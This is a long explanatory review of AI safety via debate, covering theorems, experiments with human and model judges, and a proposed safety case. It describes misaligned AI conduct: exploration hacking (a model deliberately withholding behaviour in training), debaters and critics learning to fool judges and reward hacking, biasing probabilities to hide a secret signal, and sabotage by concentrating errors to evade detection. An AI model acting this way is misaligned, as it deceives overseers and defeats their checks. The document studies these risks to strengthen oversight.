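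The damage depends on which verdicts are wrong. If the judge missed the convincing argument at random 5% of the time, the debaters could try all 40 arguments twice in 40 rounds, and only one such search in 400 would miss it. Lechner and colleagues also give an example with random errors, but those errors always favour the wrong answer and affect a third of all rounds. The verdicts then carry no information, and the debaters are wrong half the time forever. If errors affected less than a third of rounds, the majority of past verdicts would eventually favour the right answer. The result is therefore most worrying for judges who keep making the same mistake.

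### Whether an AI system's advantage is learned

Lechner and colleagues also object to how complexity theorists describe powerful AI systems. If a standard hypothesis about physics and computers holds, no machine is likely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. If a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the proteins that exist in nature. They conclude that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning.

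This is a good objection to the 2018 theorem, which gives debaters unlimited computing power. It is weaker against the later protocols, in which honest debaters work in polynomial time. Irving says that prover-estimator debate gives both debaters a common set of functions to represent the heuristics a model has learned. A system can also have a large computational advantage over people without solving any problem that complexity theorists would call hard, for example by reading a million lines of code in an hour.

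The paper's model doesn't quite fit its argument either. In the model, the judge's rule defines the truth and the debaters don't know it, but if an AI system has learned facts that people haven't, it is the judge who lacks knowledge. Real debaters also start out knowing a good deal about people from their training data, so d might be small for them, though someone would have to measure it. And if AI systems succeed because nature produces only certain problems, a bound for typical sequences of questions would be more informative than one for the worst sequence.

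### Moves that training never sees

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries. A model that understands this could avoid certain behaviour during training to prevent training from reinforcing it. Researchers call this exploration hacking.

Suppose a debater tries to hide a strong counterargument from people. If it used the argument in 1% of 10,000 debates, training would reward it about 100 times, and it would probably learn to use the argument regularly. If it used the argument only once in a million debates, the argument would almost certainly never come up during training. The debater's score would level off, and developers might think it had found its best strategy.

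Buhl and colleagues want developers to have "exploration guarantees", evidence that a model isn't passing up much reward. They don't yet know how to get such guarantees, but they suggest several tests. In one, developers could sample many answers from a model they trust and keep the best. If these score higher than the trained debater's answers, the debater is missing better answers, perhaps on purpose. This test can reveal only answers that the trusted model can find.

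Buhl and colleagues also suggest freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that debater was probably already playing well. But this assumes that the opponent is trying, and an opponent that is a copy of the same model might hold back for the same reason as the frozen debater. They expect that developers will need new methods that examine a model's internal workings.

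An advantage of this approach is that developers don't have to define or detect scheming. They only have to find out whether the model could have earned more reward than it did. This question is more precise than whether the model is safe, which somewhat supports the theorists' hope that a theorem's conditions are easier to test than safety itself. But nobody can yet answer either question reliably for a very capable model.

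Theorists could also change the rules of the debate. UK AISI asks for a protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking, and suggests letting debaters propose extensions to answers that are correct but could be better. If one debater held back, its opponent could then add what was missing. This wouldn't help if both debaters withheld the same move.

### Judges who are wrong in unknown places

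Irving points out that if people are systematically biased, the answer debate is meant to reproduce may itself be unsafe. He is particularly worried about using scalable oversight for automated safety research, because people like to believe a new safety scheme will work.

Asking more people removes random mistakes but not shared ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause such systematic errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect these errors in the many parts of alignment research without clear criteria for success.

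Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, weakens the assumption of a reliable judge by allowing people to be wrong on a fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which. To model these errors, the paper lets debater B, who is trying to refute A, choose up to a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, B can replace the judge's answer with any other.

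If both debaters have unlimited computing power, A can win only with an argument that survives every such set of changes. The judge's actual mistakes are one of the sets B could have chosen, so they can't make a false claim win. Irving did not know how much of this would hold for debaters with limited computing power.

The rule also needs a distribution of questions over which to measure ε. Trained debaters may give judges very different questions from the ones people normally get. A debater might steer towards strange, rare questions that people usually get wrong, so a judge who is right about 99% of ordinary questions could be wrong in most debates.

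Measuring ε over ordinary questions can also make the rule far too strict, because any single topic is a tiny part of those questions and B can change the judge's answers on all of it. If there are a million ordinary questions and ε is 1%, B may change the answers to 10,000 of them. If A's case depends on 99 papers about one drug, B can change the judge's answers about all of them, and A loses even if every paper supports the drug. Wei Dai, a commenter, raised this problem with an example about computer programs.

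Developers could instead measure ε over the questions that trained debaters actually raise. They can collect these questions, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly. When Dai asked how anyone could check this without a source of correct answers, Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes give better answers to compare with. When such answers aren't available, he suggested raising ε until the method stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it a little. This gives developers the largest safety margin that still allows useful work, but people's real error rate may be larger than ε.

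B's set of questions is also far too large to write down. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes making a frozen copy of B, called Cliff, before the debate and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. The judge can test Cliff on random questions to make sure it doesn't reject too many. But Cliff must work out a great deal in advance, and Irving did not see how to let it do this gradually.

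### Why the theorems must work for any judge

A protocol might do better if it could rely on known regularities in human judgement. Most theorists of debate avoid this and look for results that relativise, meaning they hold for any oracle. Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall argued for this requirement in 2025, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) relates it to other theory about scaling oversight.

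Irving and Marshall's reason comes from the proof that a weak checker can settle any problem in PSPACE by questioning one untrusted machine. The proof turns logic into arithmetic. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "x and y" becomes x × y, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). When x and y are each 0 or 1, these formulas give the same answers as the logic.

The formulas also accept other numbers. If x is 3 and y is 5, "and" gives 15 and "or" gives −7. These values mean nothing as logic, but the checker can use them to catch lies. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false claim about a formula will almost always fail at a random one. (The actual proof uses remainders after division by a large prime, to keep the numbers small.)

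A human judge can say whether a study has a clear flaw, but can't give a verdict when one of the facts has the value 3 instead of true or false. The proof needs verdicts for such values, so it fails once the problem includes human judgement. A different proof wouldn't help in general, because the theorem is false relative to almost every random oracle.

Two competing debaters can still reach PSPACE with any oracle, because they argue until the only question left is one the judge can answer. But a debate theorem has to assume that one debater tries to expose the other's lies, which is a stronger assumption than the arithmetical theorem makes. That theorem protects the checker even when the single machine it faces is entirely malicious.

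For NEXP, the arithmetical version allows two machines to plan their false answers together, as long as they can't communicate once the checker starts asking questions. The version that works for any oracle again requires them to compete. Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of human judgements needed, but it applies only if the protocol treats the judge as a black box.

Irving and Marshall call their requirement a heuristic and would welcome a useful exception. A protocol can also meet the requirement by working for every oracle, yet still fail when the oracle's advice is bad or when neither debater can find the flaw in an argument.

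### When a person carries out a check wrongly

A single AI system may be enough when a claim has a definite answer that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider a person who reviews such a claim through a series of small checks and may get any of them wrong.

Suppose a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the person performs it correctly with probability at least c. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

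1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. After each pass, the person divides a running score by this bound, and accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the AI system says.

Their main example is a conference schedule meant to have no conflicts. The organiser picks a requirement at random, such as that a certain speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and compares the times with the original records. Each check is easy, but checking at random can be very inefficient. If only one of 100 requirements fails, each check has a 1% chance of finding it. A perfect reviewer needs 299 random checks to bring δ down to 5%, about three times as many as checking every requirement once. The schedule has the same weakness as a long proof in the debate protocols.

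Other tasks have much better checks. To test a claimed product of two large matrices, a reviewer can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results, which catches a wrong product at least half the time. With δ at 5%, a reviewer who performs 99% of checks correctly needs five passes, and an honest system that always responds properly gets a true claim accepted at least 95% of the time. If the reviewer performs only 90% of checks correctly, six passes are needed, and the guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims falls to 53%. Each added pass lowers the chance of accepting a false claim, but it also gives the reviewer another chance to reject a true one by mistake.

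The theorem requires c to hold after any response the AI system might give. A reviewer who is 99% accurate with plain answers might do much worse when a persuasive model argues that a failed check was really a pass. Zhang and colleagues used a second language model as the checker in their simulations, so they did not measure how reliable people are. To use the theorem, someone would have to measure c with human reviewers while a model tries to confuse them.

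### Honest arguments that serve another purpose

Even if training succeeds and the judge makes no mistakes, the winning debater may have several good arguments to choose from. Holland and colleagues imagine a debater that must show a bridge is unsafe. It could pick true evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, even though the debate isn't about who is to blame. The judge would reach the right verdict but might also come away with an opinion the debater wanted them to have.

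They prove a version of this for the 2023 protocol in which A gives a probability for each step of a computation. Because the protocol has to tolerate small errors, A can signal a secret yes or no by making every probability slightly too high or slightly too low, and still win about as often as before. The information about the secret in the record grows with the square of the bias times the number of steps, until the record reveals the whole secret.

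This channel is slow. In the easiest case, where the protocol's sensitivity constant K is 1, the proof allows a bias of just under 1/2,400. At that bias, A would need nearly six million steps to convey a single yes or no, ignoring constant factors. An arguer who can choose which evidence to present has much more freedom, but Holland and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover that case. The theorem also measures how much information the record contains, not whether the judge notices it or changes an opinion because of it.

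Holland and colleagues' remedy is to let B object to a steady bias over many steps. Over 10,000 steps, B can expose a bias of 1/15,000, but the judge then has to audit all of them. A could still evade this check by switching the direction of the bias in a prearranged pattern, so that the errors average out. Holland and colleagues claim only to have limited the strategy they studied.

In the theorems, honesty means giving the right answer and defending it with accurate claims. To show that the debater also has no other purpose, developers need a further argument, such as the one attempted in *Unexploitable search*.

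### What theorists can prove and what someone has to measure

More theory would help with some of these gaps, because theorists have analysed only simple versions of the problem. But they can't prove how often people are wrong or how a particular model behaves in training.

| Assumption | What theorists could still provide | What experimenters would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Training finds the honest strategy | Conditions under which a given training rule converges on typical questions | How close trained debaters come to the best play in games where someone knows what it is |
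| Debaters don't hold back | A protocol that rewards the opponent for finding a withheld move | Whether the proposed tests catch models that researchers have taught to hold back |
| People's errors are rare enough | A limit on the damage for a given ε, even with limited debaters | The error rate on questions that debaters choose, and whether the errors cluster by subject |
| People perform checks correctly | Protocols that need fewer or easier checks | How often people slip when a model is trying to confuse them |
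| Winning honestly has no harmful side effects | Rules that leave debaters less choice among winning arguments | How far a selection of true evidence can change people's other beliefs |

People's error rate is probably the hardest of these to measure, for the reason Dai gave. Experimenters can use questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't, then let trained debaters look for the judge's weak points. The experimenters would still have to assume that people make similar errors on harder questions. UK AISI recommends using human debaters where language models aren't yet good enough to follow a protocol, so researchers can begin these measurements before they have superhuman debaters.

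## What debate experiments with people and models show

Most debate experiments use simpler protocols than the theorems do. Two models argue for a few turns about a whole answer, and then a person or a weaker model decides who is right. The experimenters know the correct answer, so they can count the judge's mistakes. These experiments can't confirm or refute a theorem, but they can test some of its assumptions, especially that the judge can settle a dispute correctly and that training leads to good play.

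### Debates about hidden passages

In the best-known early experiments, debaters argued about a short story that the judge could not read. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that people judged more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker model judges, and that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. The same year, Zachary Kenton's team at Google DeepMind found that when judges could see everything the debaters saw, they were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered the question on their own.

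Consultancy can be an unfairly weak comparison for debate. Julian Michael said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the AI judge in one earlier study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore trained a better calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), and found that stronger debaters still made the judge more accurate.

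These results support one idea behind the theorems, that a debater can point the judge to the decisive evidence so the judge doesn't have to search for it. We can infer less from them about a judge who has all the evidence but can't understand it, such as a person faced with a large program. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so some of the gain probably came from debaters finding quotations.

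### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues let the judge see everything the debaters saw. One model wrote a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and both argued for two rounds before a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its own solution without a critic.

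They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict to see how often it had done its own checking.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic (points) | Judge checked for itself, without a critic | With a critic |
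|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

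Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

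In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Approving wrong solutions is the more important kind of error in training because it rewards them. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not help the judge as much, so the gain did not come simply from more computing power.

The gpt-oss result fits poorly with the theorems' assumption that the judge is an oracle whose answer depends only on the final question. This judge behaved differently when another model had already given an opinion. A protocol could hide the earlier argument and show the judge one narrow question, but Elasky and colleagues did not test this. Their critic could also agree with the solution and had not been trained to win, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a judge copes with a dishonest opponent.

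### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on judges who start out with mistaken beliefs. About half of the 507 people recruited began with a false belief about the topic. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement about a little-known technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and another copy defended a false one. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and the judges chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate.

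Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which works out to 15 more correct judges out of 92. Consultancy changed accuracy little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is encouraging, but the judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have given 50%. With 92 judges, the margin of error on 57.6% is about ten points in either direction. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but it did not clearly make the judges more accurate than guessing. The theorems require much more of the judge, though they also give the judge an easier question than the whole dispute.

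Accuracy was higher when verdicts were filtered or weighted by the judges' confidence. Carro and colleagues pooled the judges who had read debates and found that 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right. Weighting votes by confidence raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

The results for model judges were mixed:

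- GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%.
- Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could have been chance.
- Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Some models did correct their judgements, so the paper's title is too strong. The comparison with people is also uneven. Most of the larger models already knew the answers, so they had little room to improve. In other trials, Carro and colleagues used instructions to give the models false beliefs, and a model that kept such a belief may have been following those instructions.

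Carro and colleagues' panels of model judges are more informative about the theorems, because majority votes can't remove errors that the voters share. They put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and let them discuss each debate. A judge that was the only one with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge that was the only one with the wrong answer. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

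Panels of different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. But Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different personas, so they can't tell whether the mix of models or the mix of personas made the difference. The debaters defended assigned statements instead of looking for claims that would fool the judge, so the results measure average-case performance, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge.

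### When the debaters are more capable than the judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight gets worse as the supervised system grows more capable relative to its overseer. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about ten games in eleven. A model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, served as the measure of its general ability. They had models play four games against each other and fitted lines to show how skill at each game rises with general ability.

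| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success when the other side is 400 points ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, as a group of five villagers, which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

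Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely above chance, since a judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time. Random play almost never succeeds in the other games, so their lower success rates are weak evidence that debate is safer.

The estimates also assume that developers bridge the gap in whatever number of steps works best. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. For example, if two steps each have an 80% chance of success, both succeed only 64% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated these estimates from the fitted lines without running the chains, and they expect success to fall further as the gap widens.

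The shape of the lines for debate is more encouraging than the estimate. More capable models were better judges, but not noticeably better at misleading judges as debaters. Engels and colleagues expected this because extra persuasiveness in one debater tends to cancel extra persuasiveness in its opponent. A debate theorem relies on a stronger version of the same effect. But these debaters were not trained to win, and a capable judge may have been able to answer the questions, which were about common misconceptions, without help. On another set of questions, more capable models were hardly better at judging either.

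Backdoor Code shows why such trends are hard to extrapolate. More capable attackers won more often, but mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked. They were no better at getting a working flaw past the overseer. If later attackers could all write working flaws, the trend among them might be quite different.

### Letting the debaters agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the contest with a search for agreement. Two expert models start with different answers, look for the crux of their disagreement, and may each adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weak judge then gives the final answer. The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two experts was right.

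Jiang and colleagues report that the method improved the judge's accuracy by 12.9%. These are percentage points, from 49.2% with standard debate to 62.1%, which is a relative improvement of about 26%. The size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison:

| Source of the answer | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as experts | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking as experts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
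| Judge after a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge after two independent explanations | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better expert alone, with no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate did about as well as picking one of the experts at random. The cooperative method beat two independent explanations by only about five points on average, and it did worse than them with one of the two pairs. Always accepting the better expert's first answer would have beaten the cooperative method on average, but the developer would have to know which expert was better.

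The judge contributed very little. The experts agreed on at least 96% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method therefore mostly measures whether two models can correct each other. It may be a good way to get answers from models that are trying to help, but it is weak oversight, because a judge who accepts almost every agreement will rarely catch a false one.

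Jiang and colleagues' result is good evidence that untrained debate can be a poor way to combine two experts' knowledge, but they assume that both experts follow their instructions and reason reliably. They say that a dishonest model would make debate and disagreement resolution "similarly vulnerable", but their experiment doesn't test this. Debate theorems address this case, in which one side lies and the other has a reason to expose it. Under the cooperative method, a liar could refuse to concede and wait for the honest expert to give in.

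### Training with debate

The theorems are mostly about training, whereas the recent experiments above only evaluate the output of existing models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the theorists' setting. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model, rather than a person, scores the answers.

Researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

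Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that imitated the judge. The judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model kept the accuracy it had reached.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy with debate stayed stable than that it peaked two points higher, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Slower learning may explain some of this stability, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent half of each batch on the critic. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because accuracy levelled off after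 about 40% of training and did not collapse afterwards.

The critic learned to fool the judge instead of becoming honest. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising criticisms longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. Even then the critic learned to quibble about the wording of problems, whether it was told to attack every solution or to confirm the correct ones. They think debate training will probably teach models to fool the judge by default unless developers restrict the players, but they worry that a word limit also prevents the critic from explaining subtle errors.

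In practice, the word limit determined whether the critic had to find real mistakes. An oracle judge would reach the same verdict whatever the length of the criticism, so this is the clearest experimental evidence that the assumptions about the judge matter. Nothing in the theorems indicates that this game needed a word limit.

Another trial suggests that the judge limited the critic's progress. When Kenton and colleagues trained the critic using the correct answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. A debate theorem assumes that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can show it to the judge. In this trial, the critic found that hard to learn even when it was rewarded for doing so.

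They also told the model to give wrong answers and found that training overcame the instruction, with or without a critic. They call this a relatively mild test. A model that misbehaves because of its instructions can still try correct answers and be rewarded for them, so the trial provides little evidence about exploration hacking.

According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues also raised accuracy, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. The model in that experiment had nearly mastered its easier set of problems before training began, which may explain part of the difference. Together, the two experiments suggest that debate training can work, but that its success depends on details the theorems don't cover.

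Developers have used a related idea on a larger scale to train models to write mathematical proofs. In 2025, Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a verifier to find flaws in proofs, then used its scores to train a proof-writing model. They added a check on whether the flaws were real, because a verifier can otherwise earn rewards by inventing them. This check resembles an extra round of debate, but the verifier was rewarded for grading accurately, not for beating an opponent, and the process began with proofs that human experts had graded. The work shows that criticism can be a useful training signal when good grades are available at the start.

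### How long models can argue

Irving doubts that experiments like these can show much about superhuman debaters, because current models "can't get beyond a couple of turns" of adversarial argument before their accuracy drops. He told 80,000 Hours that a superintelligent model would not have this weakness, so researchers already know that they are not testing under the right conditions.

The published experiments support the weaker claim that extra turns often don't help. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, 94% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same in the pairs where debate had helped. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from a rebuttal with their usual judge. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, a rebuttal did help. It brought the trained model's accuracy almost back to what a critic alone had achieved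 with the usual judge. The critic still invented quotations, and the other side replied in capital letters.

None of these results show the turn-by-turn loss of accuracy that Irving describes. But the exchanges lasted at most five turns, so the results don't show whether accuracy would fall in longer ones.

These debates differ from the theorems more in what each turn does than in the number of turns. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, each round narrows the dispute to one part of the claim, so a longer debate leaves the judge with an easier question. In most of the experiments, each turn adds more argument about the same answer, and the judge reads all of it.

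Irving's point applies less to the 2023 doubly-efficient protocol, in which the second debater only has to name one wrong step for the judge to check. Kenton and colleagues' training experiment is close to this, except that their judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. A judge who found a flaw in the reasoning might still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer was correct. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. Existing models could test the theorem more directly if the judge ruled only on the disputed step.

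The newer protocols have had less testing. The only published test of the prover-estimator debate proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues appears to be Guan and Hou's experiment with small language models, in which neither side learned to play well. In the other experiments, the losing side isn't asked to estimate probabilities, and nobody is rewarded for betting against such estimates. Those experiments also don't measure ρ, the sensitivity of a conclusion to errors in its parts, so the expectation that ρ is small for many legal and scientific arguments is still an informed guess.

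A critic can reply to Irving that a theory is hard to correct if its supporters can always say the experiments came too early. Barnes's debates between people showed where the 2018 theorem needed correction. And if short, failed debates between current models are poor evidence against the theorems, as Irving argues, then the successful training runs of Kenton and colleagues are also poor evidence for them.

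The critic's complaint is fair given the existing evidence, but much of the theory could be tested now. People can already hold the long debates that models can't, and experts could estimate ρ by analyzing real arguments, without AI debaters. No available experiment can test a debate in which both debaters are far more capable than every judge.

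## How proponents plan to combine proofs with experiments

Nobody can yet observe a debate between two superhuman AIs before a human judge, so proponents want to build the argument for debate from claims that people can prove or measure now. They organise the work around a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, with evidence for each step. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a system that does not exist. Much of its evidence is hypothetical, because they wanted to find out which evidence researchers still lack.

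Proponents imagine a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy answers developers' questions and cannot run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, give it perhaps 12 hours to do work that would take a human one or two weeks, take out its paper, and reset the datacentre. The danger proponents examine most closely is sabotage, such as a paper with faked results.

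### The four claims in the debate safety case

The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has made the model good at the debate game.
2. A model that is good at the game is mostly honest, meaning that it gives correct answers to all but a small fraction of questions.
3. The error rate stays low while the company uses the model.
4. In this setting, that many errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

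For the first claim, theorists can prove that a good pair of debaters exists and needs only a practical amount of computing. The proof for prover-estimator debate comes close to this if each split has few parts. Experimenters can check whether further training still raises the debaters' rewards. If it doesn't, training has converged, but perhaps not near the best play. The theoretical evidence that training would find the best play is weak, because it comes from games small enough to list every strategy in a table. Buhl and colleagues guess that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong, but they call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the box for evidence blank.

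The second claim is hard to check because nobody has a set of correct answers to compare against. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with a hypothetical procedure, M, which would explore every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge every branch. M would take far too much computation to run. Theorists can prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, but finding out whether M's answers are true mostly requires experiments.

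M could be wrong even if every judge did well. A dishonest debater might use a word in different senses in different sub-claims, and a judge who sees only one branch would not notice. The OpenAI team added cross-examination to its human debates for this reason. It would help here too, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

Experimenters would also have to measure how often human judges are wrong and how often the model that imitates them departs from what they would say. Trial debates in mathematics, where the answers are known, could provide evidence about the human errors. As evidence that the model imitates people accurately, Buhl and colleagues would rely on tests showing that it isn't capable of misrepresenting them on purpose, but they doubt that this will work for very capable judge models. They leave another box blank for evidence for the stability assumption, which says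 that small errors don't change M's answers.

Developers would support the third claim by continuing to train the model while they use it. They would submit all of its answers and actions to debate and update the model at regular intervals. A finished paper would have to win several debates in a row before anyone used it. Repetition doesn't help with a blind spot that all the debates share, and it can reject good papers. A sound paper that wins each of ten independent debates 95% of the time wins all ten only about 60% of the time.

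A theorem could limit the total damage. Let L be the most harm one decision can do, k the number of decisions between updates, T the total number of decisions and ε the error rate. Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound that grows in proportion to

L × (k√T + εT).

The first term covers the time the model takes to adapt, and the second covers errors that debate misses. If the hidden constant is 1, the model makes a million decisions with an update every 100, and ε is 0.001, then the first term is 100,000 L and the second is 1,000 L, so updating twice as often would lower this bound far more than a perfect reward would. The bound is useful only if L is small, which the developer has to ensure because a theorist can't prove it.

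For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every remaining error and ask how many bad actions the agent would need for effective sabotage. Suppose it needs ten, and it averages one error per run of 1,000 actions. If errors occur at random, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But an agent that concentrated its errors, making ten in every tenth run and none in the others, would have the same average and might succeed in 10% of runs.

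Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for runs to coordinate, although copies of the same model might act alike without communicating. The estimate that sabotage takes ten bad actions would have to come from people who try to work out how they would carry out the sabotage, because no theorem can show it.

The third and fourth claims fail if a few bad actions could cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues suggest having the model debate possible actions before it takes one, but they are far from confident that this would work. Their main hope for the sketch is more limited, namely that an early system in a careful setting might do alignment research that people need before they build anything more dangerous.

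Some safety researchers doubt that this kind of document should be called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for AI alignment often justify a finished system, while engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, which predates the system and includes training during use. But the sketch starts from a training method and sets out what would make it safe, whereas an engineer would usually start from the hazards.

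### Experiments that bear on later models

UK AISI describes three kinds of experiment that could provide evidence about models nobody has built yet, whereas an ordinary benchmark measures how well a model performs now.

In sandwiching, a person works with a model on a task too hard for that person, and an expert marks the result. For example, a programmer who knows little about cryptography could use debate to review a change to encryption software, and a cryptographer could check the verdict. This tests whether an oversight method makes up for the person's missing expertise. But the expert has to be able to do the task, and the institute warns that tasks people can check may be unusually easy to oversee.

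If a theorist has proved that a method keeps working on harder tasks as long as some assumption holds, experimenters can test that assumption, which may not require superhuman tasks. The theorem matters most in this approach, because without it nobody would know which assumption to test. The experimental result still applies to later models only if the assumption doesn't become less true as models improve.

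In the third approach, one team trains a model to have a bad goal, using any data and methods it likes within a computing budget. A second team applies the oversight method without knowing what the first team did. The researchers then measure how much of the bad behaviour remains. This is a harder test than one in which the method's designers choose the flaw, though the first team can plant only the goals it can think of.

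Bowkis and colleagues also suggest taking known answers from research projects that finished after a model's training cutoff. Researchers could give the model the notes, logs and code from partway through a project and ask it to continue. The experimenters would know how the project turned out, but the judge would not. Bowkis and colleagues further propose testing whether models can combine correlated evidence, using sets of events that depend on each other.

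### Dividing the gaps among specialists

The institute treats each gap in a safety case as a separate problem that an expert might solve without understanding the whole argument. One such problem is finding the circumstances in which a model would behave badly. Researchers who study a network's internal workings can try to build a tool for this, while debate theorists assume the tool exists and work out what a protocol could do with it. The institute thinks the known problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as now work on alignment.

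The institute's Alignment Project, which funds some of this work, began with more than £15 million. Irving reported over 800 applications from 42 countries, about 100 of them very promising, and a shortfall of £13–17 million. The fund eventually supported 60 projects, so money still limited how much work it could support. When people who had run the fund launched Resolution in 2026, they mentioned the fund's size but no result that had filled a gap in the debate argument.

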